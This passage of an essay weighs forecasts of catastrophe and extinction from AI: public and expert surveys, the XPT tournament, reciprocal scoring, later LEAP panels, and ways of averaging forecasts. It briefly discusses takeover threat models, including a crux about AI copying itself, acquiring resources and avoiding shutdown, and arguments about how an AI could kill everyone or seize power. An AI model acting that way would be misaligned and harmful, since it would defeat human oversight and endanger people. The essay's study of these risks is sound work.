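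The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we don't know which mattered. A new survey could separate them by giving the same rare events as percentages, or by asking for odds after everyday examples such as a die landing on five. The rarest event known to be on the list had a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the median answers were slightly lower. That looks like anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen.

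The odds are not obviously more accurate than the percentages. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes is probably much too low, because it has to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI as well as every natural danger. But the experiment does show that a survey of the public can produce either a frightening number or a negligible one, depending on how the question is presented.

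### Would experts do the same?

Nobody seems to have tried the experiment on AI researchers, but critics of the 2023 survey suspect that many of them also meant "extremely unlikely" when they wrote 5%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to doubt this in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to believe as clumsy attempts at a tiny number. Researchers who have thought more about the subject have had more chance to correct themselves, yet they don't give lower figures. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect.

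Her first point is weaker than it looks. The critics are objecting to people starting with a feeling and picking a number that sounds small, not to rounding, and 5% is as natural a choice as 1% for someone doing that. The point about higher answers is much stronger. If everyone among the ten imaginary researchers who said 5% or less really meant one in a million, the median would fall from 5% to one in a million, but the mean would fall only from 16.3% to 15%, because the other four would still say 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. In the real survey, 47% gave at least 10% on the same question. So the median of 5%, the figure people usually quote, is the most exposed to this problem. The finding that nearly half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more would still hold, unless they too were just choosing numbers to express a feeling.

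Training in mathematics, and having settled views before the survey arrives, should make researchers less sensitive to the change of format than the public, whose answers moved by a factor of 600,000. But even a factor of a thousand would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000. Wording has already affected the researchers' answers, since naming a cause doubled their median, and swapping "tasks" for "occupations" moved a forecast by 69 years. Those effects are far smaller than the one on the public, but all the alternative wordings kept the percentages, so they didn't test the change of format.

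Grace and colleagues already give different wordings to random groups of researchers, so they could easily add a version that asks for odds. The results would largely settle whether asking for odds changes the answers.

### Individual estimates in the press

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, usually puts the risk from AI at 10% to 20%, but he has used that figure for two different outcomes. On BBC radio in December 2024, he gave it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years. In a CBS interview in April 2025, he gave it as the chance that AI takes over, and added that it was just a wild guess. If AI can take over without causing extinction, the chance of extinction should be lower than the chance of takeover.

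It is fair to call his 10% to 20% a guess, as are most of the numbers in these surveys, so the difference between his estimate and someone else's 8% or 25% isn't meaningful.

His estimate isn't unusual either. It is above the median of the researchers' survey and close to the mean. The press hears less from people with lower estimates, probably because their views make duller headlines. In 2023, 42% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, while about one in ten, some 270 people in this survey alone, gave them at least a 25% chance. Journalists can therefore easily find an expert with a high or a low estimate.

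## What happened when experts and proven forecasters debated the risk?

Few people in those surveys had to defend their answers to anyone who disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to make forecasters do exactly that. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the group sizes the other way round, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so they must be the larger group.)

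Over the tournament's four stages, participants explained their forecasts in writing, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments. The institute offered prizes for explanations that persuaded other people and made their forecasts more accurate.

Neither group was a random sample. The organisers advertised with a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Two comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* give figures for both groups. About 42% of the experts had reportedly attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts reportedly dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually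 interested in catastrophes, or unusually worried about them.

Not all the experts were AI researchers; they included graduate students in biology and generalists from think tanks, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worries about AI more than most, says in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

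### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

A tournament can pay people for accurately forecasting next month's oil price, but not extinction by 2100. For questions about dates after 2030, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In the basic version, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organisers split people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions.

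To see why this might encourage honest work, suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, their best chance of matching her is to do it too.

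This assumes that everyone who studies the arguments will reach the same answer. But the reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI risk all studied the same argument, and their overall probability estimates differed by a factor of millions.

Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical version. Let θ be the true value, f a person's forecast and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts. She loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth, because she cares about being right, and π(f − f̄)² for missing the average, because of the prize. Her best forecast is then

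f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

If she thinks the others are unbiased and have evidence as good as hers, she expects their average to match her own estimate, so she reports what she believes. But if she thinks they are biased, she has a reason to move her forecast towards theirs. Suppose she puts the risk at 20%, expects the others to average 4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is (20 + 3 × 4)/4, or 8%.

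Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster has a reason to ignore an obscure paper if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Large teams help. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the paper, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But even a large team can't find what employees of AI companies know but aren't allowed to share. The method also depends on participants making an effort and not colluding with friends on the other team.

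The XPT used a different version, in which participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Their score came from their predictions about the two groups, so they neither lost money by holding an unusual view nor gained directly from being right about the risk.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people online to forecast outcomes such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, a second (the reciprocal scoring group) for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had the same prizes awarded by lottery. Their median error scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as paying for accuracy, but did slightly worse on a second measure, which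 covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible.

That is good evidence for short-term questions where people can look up recent figures and the panel has a strong record, but much weaker evidence for forecasts of an unprecedented event in 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such scores a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily, as imperfect substitutes for accuracy. The great advantage of these scores is that forecasters can find out within days how well they predicted one another.

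### What the two groups forecast

The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. For extinction, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
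| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Population falls below 5,000 | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These aren't forecasts of AI takeover. A takeover that killed few people wouldn't count as either outcome, while a war fought with AI weapons could count as a catastrophe even if people stayed in charge.

The groups disagree about when extinction might happen as well as how likely it is. Over 90% of the superforecasters' extinction risk falls after 2050, compared with about 63% of the experts'. They are much closer on how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing the median extinction risk by the median catastrophe risk for 2100 gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so most of the disagreement is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

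The superforecasters gave low estimates but didn't dismiss the problem. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share.

In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all the AI experts.

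The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other people's forecasts. If that skill goes with accuracy about the distant future, the superforecasters' lower numbers deserve more weight. But Hadshar points out that they outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

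### Four months with little movement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the institute, even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, despite the prizes for persuasion.

Some of the reasons were mundane. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described hastily written notes and waits of over a week for a reply. One had forgotten his own reasoning by the time replies came. He spent about 90 minutes on one forecast about pandemics and hardly got to know his team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. Another wanted to set up calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread.

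Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a deeper reason, which is that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. This fits the explanation, but someone who believed in a real danger decades away would make similar forecasts. People who put the risk too low are also as unlikely to be proven wrong soon as people who put it too high.

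### Suppose advanced AI arrives by 2070

One possible reason for the gap is that superforecasters doubted that AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous. After the tournament, the institute tested this by asking participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. It defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as much as that would.

| Median chance of extinction | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 AI experts |
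|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row differs from the tournament results because it covers only people who answered the later survey.)

Assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 and tripled the experts'. When the institute asked instead about transformative AI (AI that makes the world economy grow by over 15% in a year), the superforecasters gave the same answers and the experts gave 3% and 5%. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive therefore explain part of the superforecasters' low estimates, but not the whole difference between the groups, because the experts' estimate for 2100 is still six times as high when both groups assume AGI.

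However, the later questions asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from *any* cause by 2100 was 1%. If they took the new question literally, the assumption of AGI made little difference to their forecasts. Hadshar treats the answers as forecasts of extinction caused by AI, and most people probably understood the question that way.

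### Eight weeks with the best opponents

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers started recruiting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

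In this format, called an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

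They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, but used a narrower definition than usual. It covered extinction, or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left a large, prosperous population under AI control wouldn't count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
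|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% wasn't entirely due to the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had taken the risk more seriously than they expected after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell slightly.

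Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. But the institute had picked people because they disagreed, and partly for their ability to explain their views. Undecided people might have changed their minds more.

### Which evidence would change their minds?

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

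A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change someone's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and a question with a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these average to the 25% she started with (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). At least half the participants in each group had a question about as informative as this one.

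One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while its absence would reassure the worried side a little, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. But in a typical pairing of one person from each side, the answer was expected to narrow the gap only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

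This sounds disappointing, but it follows partly from the rule Carlsmith used to check his own estimate: a person who thinks the risk is very low can't also expect to raise her estimate dramatically, though she could still do so if something happened that she considered very unlikely.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the worried participants were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies or try to seize power. Forecasts of AI's economic effects, a popular subject of argument, mattered little. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a highly informative question for both groups.

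### The arguments behind the numbers

The sceptics' most concrete argument is that killing everyone is very hard. One XPT team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand people belong to isolated groups that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. An AI would have little reason to hunt them down, and a catastrophe that left 5,000 survivors wouldn't count as extinction. Another team argued that armed forces would attack a hostile AI while it was still trying to secure the chips, mines and robots it needed.

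The worried side replied that an AI could kill everyone, even in the remotest villages, without hunting them down. It might use up resources that people need to live, or change the climate to suit its machines. It could also attack in many ways, including with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or a technology nobody has thought of, and might need to succeed only once.

The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people is a good reason to rate extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement. In the 2023 project, the institute also asked participants for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. An AI could do that without reaching remote villages, yet the median sceptic gave 1% and the median worried participant 32%.

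There is more disagreement about how society would respond. Some XPT participants expected governments to regulate AI, companies to keep it away from critical systems, and AI itself to help with safety research. Others thought AI would get control of critical systems because it would run them much more efficiently, and that safety research was already falling behind. If AI improved very suddenly, there might be little time to correct mistakes.

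These arguments rest on different views about what usually happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world mostly changes slowly, and some XPT participants added that AI enthusiasts have a record of predicting too much too soon. The worried group started from the extinction of large animals when humans arrived, and trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did. Eight weeks of discussion didn't settle this dispute about reference classes, which also divides Hanson and Yudkowsky.

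Much of the disagreement was also about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median worried participant at 88%). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm, and that many jobs would still need people.

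Over the next thousand years, the two groups' median probabilities of a bad outcome were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. This question covered extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, so the closer agreement comes from a wider set of outcomes as well as a longer period. The sceptics' median still suggests that many of them are not confident that AI will turn out well, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

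### Slow or rapid progress: the forecasts of 2026

The XPT ended a month before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that AI has since progressed faster than most participants expected. In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which provides newer forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters.

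In the ninth wave of the survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists forecast an AI-caused catastrophe in two different situations. In one, progress is slow and AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

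| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in the XPT. The 2% for slow progress almost matches the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%, and the 10% for rapid progress is close to the XPT experts' 12%. But the XPT figures are unconditional, while the 10% applies only if progress is rapid, so LEAP's experts are less worried than the XPT's. This may be largely because the XPT drew so many of its experts from effective altruism.

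Panellists on both sides agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

However, speed alone may not explain the fivefold difference. Karger, Monrad and colleagues illustrate the problem with face masks. A forecaster who believes that compulsory masks save lives may still predict *more* Covid deaths if a government introduces them, because governments are more likely to do so in a bad outbreak. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress might also have few safety rules for companies, and the 10% would include the danger from that.

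An overall estimate requires a probability for each speed of progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. This estimate is rough, partly because it combines averages with medians. Another reason is that the survey asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030, and expecting 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" isn't the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

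Newer forecasts of AGI suggest that the typical expert should give rapid progress a lower chance. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the eighth wave of forecasts, from April and May. It defines AGI as AI that beats all but the top tenth of professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 25% by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Rapid progress would require AI that is at least as capable, and also good at physical work, by 2030. If rapid progress has a 10% chance, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% with it and 2% without it, the overall risk falls to 2.8%.

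Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, though, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of how much AI will change society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. Even the new forecasts may be too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

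The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts. Like the experts, they gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date, 2047, was slightly earlier. They were more pessimistic about smaller disasters, giving a median 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. The published highlights give median forecasts of catastrophe only for the experts, so they don't show whether the gap between the two groups in the XPT has narrowed.

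The new timelines give superforecasters a reason to raise their old extinction estimate. In 2022 they put the chance of extinction at 0.225% overall and at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. If one person held both beliefs about extinction caused by AI, they would be consistent only if that person put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less. The 2026 figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The definitions of AGI differ and so do some of the people, but a superforecaster who still accepted the 1% figure would now have to put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.4% or more.

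## Is there good reason to trust any of these estimates?

Nobody can check the XPT's extinction forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) uses these questions to compare the superforecasters' accuracy with the experts', and to examine whether people who forecast the near future well give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

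### The first 38 answers

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability they gave to the results AI systems achieved on three tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard by July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
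| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four results as independent, the ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The experts' real advantage is much smaller, because the same general improvement in language models led to all four results, so they weren't independent. The experts had a better idea of how fast AI would improve, though they gave each result less than an even chance.

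Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

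Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been in the bottom 3% of participants.

However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat the trend rule. It did slightly better than the "no change" rule, though the evidence for this is weak.

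The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Their success is a poor reason to use them to forecast human extinction, because a rule that always predicts "no change" would be right every year until humans went extinct.

### Does short-term accuracy tell us whom to believe?

Short-term accuracy in the XPT gives little help in choosing between forecasters' estimates of extinction risk. The correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk the institute examined. People worried about AI and people who doubted the danger also made very similar short-term forecasts. This leaves a problem that Karger and colleagues had described before the tournament, which is that debates about the distant future tend to stall because nobody has a reliable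 way to weigh the competing claims.

In the public sample, by contrast, people who were more accurate on short-term questions tended to give lower estimates of extinction. This may only be because careless respondents do badly on those questions and also give high estimates for rare events.

So we can't use these track records to choose between the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Skill at short-term forecasting could still be relevant to extinction. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of anybody's skill, so a modest link could have gone undetected.

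The AI results do weaken one reason for a low estimate, the belief that AI will improve slowly. Superforecasters who relied on that belief now have reason to raise their estimates. But the results give no new information to those who relied on the difficulty of killing everyone, because no question in the table concerned what AI would do with its abilities or how governments would respond.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Either answer will again be evidence about AI's progress more than about its danger.

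### Why small probabilities are hard to test

Suppose a forecaster gives each disaster on a long list less than a 0.1% chance of happening. Confirming this would take about 3,000 cases without a single disaster, because a run that long would be surprising if the true rate were any higher. The figure comes from the 3/T rule that gave the upper limit on alien takeovers, with cases in place of years (3/0.001 = 3,000). If all 38 answered XPT questions had been about rare events, and none of those events had happened, that would only have ruled out rates above about 8%.

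Scoring rules don't solve this. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.000001 and a forecast of 3% has a score of 0.0009. The second forecast is 30 times the first, but the scores differ by less than 0.001. Forecasting 69% instead of 70% for something that does happen worsens the score by nearly seven times that difference.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F had the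 better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, and luck on the ordinary questions hides the tiny difference on the rare ones. If both forecast the same events, their scores would differ only where the true chance was below 1%. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would affect the comparison. A determined organisation could ask 1,000 questions about coups, earthquakes and bank failures. It would learn who is good at forecasting familiar kinds of rare events, but not whether that skill extends to superintelligence.

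*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence from psychology that most people overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that combining their forecasts doesn't necessarily remove the error. Part of the reason is that an estimate of a small probability has more room to be too high than too low. If the true chance is 0.1%, an estimate can be too high by up to 99.9 percentage points, but too low by at most 0.1.

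The general tendency to overestimate rare events is a reason to suspect that 3% for extinction is too high, and perhaps 0.38% as well. But the superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, and AI achieved it within three years. They seem to have underestimated that one, so it would be rash to lower every small probability about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They argue that a forecaster who is unsure of the right figure should therefore choose the higher end of her range, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the best answer is the mean of the range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.01%, she should say about 1.5%. That is far above the middle of her range on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't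 a distortion, because it is also the right number to use in a decision. In any case, the XPT's long-term questions gave participants a different incentive, because it scored them on how well they predicted one another's answers.

Better ways of asking about small probabilities might make these estimates more trustworthy. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and testing such methods among the five topics the tournament's organisers want to study next.

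### How much people in the same group disagree

A median of 0.38% sounds like a shared view, but the 88 superforecasters were nowhere near agreement. In the tournament's raw data, the highest estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some people answered exactly zero. David Thorstad's 0.00002%, which was the lowest of the estimates based on Carlsmith's premises, wouldn't have been among the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' answers. (His was for existential catastrophe by 2070, so the comparison is loose.)

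The 29 AI experts disagreed less, but their estimates still varied widely. Apart from two much lower answers, they were spread fairly evenly between about 0.1% and near certainty. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more.

People disagreed more, in relative terms, about shorter periods. The experts' estimates of AI extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, from a few chances in a hundred down to less than one in a billion. The gap between experts and superforecasters was also smaller for longer periods. The median expert's estimate was 200 times the median superforecaster's for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100.

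Comparing estimates by their ratios can exaggerate how much the disagreement matters, though. Estimates of one in a billion and one in a trillion differ by a factor of 1,000, but people who held either would ignore the risk. People who put the risk at 1% and 50% would want very different things from their governments, although their estimates differ by a factor of only 50. Most of the disagreement among the experts was of the second kind.

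### Five forecasts and three averages

When forecasts differ this much, the combined figure depends heavily on the method used. Say five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, the arithmetic mean is about 12%, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is about 0.35%.

| | The five forecasts | If the lowest were one in a trillion | If the highest were 10% |
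|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Geometric mean | 0.35% | 0.022% | 0.25% |

As with Freitas-Groff's reference classes, the highest figure dominates the arithmetic mean and the lowest pulls down the geometric mean. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four people said. That is a serious problem for the XPT data, where some people did answer zero. (In practice, forecasters usually take the geometric mean of the odds rather than of the probabilities, because it treats an event and its opposite in the same way. Here it gives 0.41%.)

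The geometric mean of the odds has a good record on ordinary questions. It beat both the arithmetic mean and the median on 69 questions about world politics that 1,300 people had answered. It also did best on about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. But these differences are small, and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the average did. We also have the least evidence about which average to use when some forecasts are tiny, which is when the choice matters most.

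Supporters of the geometric mean point out that the arithmetic mean discards information. Suppose someone with no special knowledge gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider gives it one in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it would barely change if the insider had said one in 10,000. An estimate based on the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1% to 0.3%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to the other two. By symmetry, each event should get one third. The geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5%, so the three add up to about 97% instead of 100%. The post also argues that one unreliable source has a limited effect on an arithmetic mean of many forecasts, because no probability can exceed 100%, whereas a single extremely small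 forecast can pull a geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero.

One reader replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people correctly say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes buying a ticket look like a good bet. Another reader used the same numbers to show that the outlier can be the one to trust. Ten people estimate the chance that you'll catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine notice that the sequence is long and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says one in ten.

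In both cases the right answer depends on why the tenth person disagrees, and an average doesn't show that. We don't know whether the people who put the chance of AI takeover at 50% are like the lottery player or the person who checked the database.

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. He argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That may be true, but the mean is still the right figure for deciding which precautions are worth taking. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50% probably lives in a safe world, but her overall probability of catastrophe is about 5%.

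The median describes the typical forecaster, but the arithmetic mean is the better starting point for decisions if we can't tell which forecaster is right. Anyone quoting a single combined figure for AI risk should say which average it is and how widely the forecasts varied. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. The XPT's medians were more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but both groups still underestimated AI progress.

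### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They argue that nobody has a good answer when a sceptic asks where a particular estimate came from. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to giving probabilities to events that happen only once. Shendruk revived their argument in September 2026, after Hubinger's post.

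They see three ways to justify an estimate. First, a forecaster can point to similar cases in the past, but they think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Second, a forecaster can rely on a tested theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would darken the sky. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computing a human brain does and estimate when machines will match it. That method rests on much weaker assumptions and doesn't address whether people would lose control.

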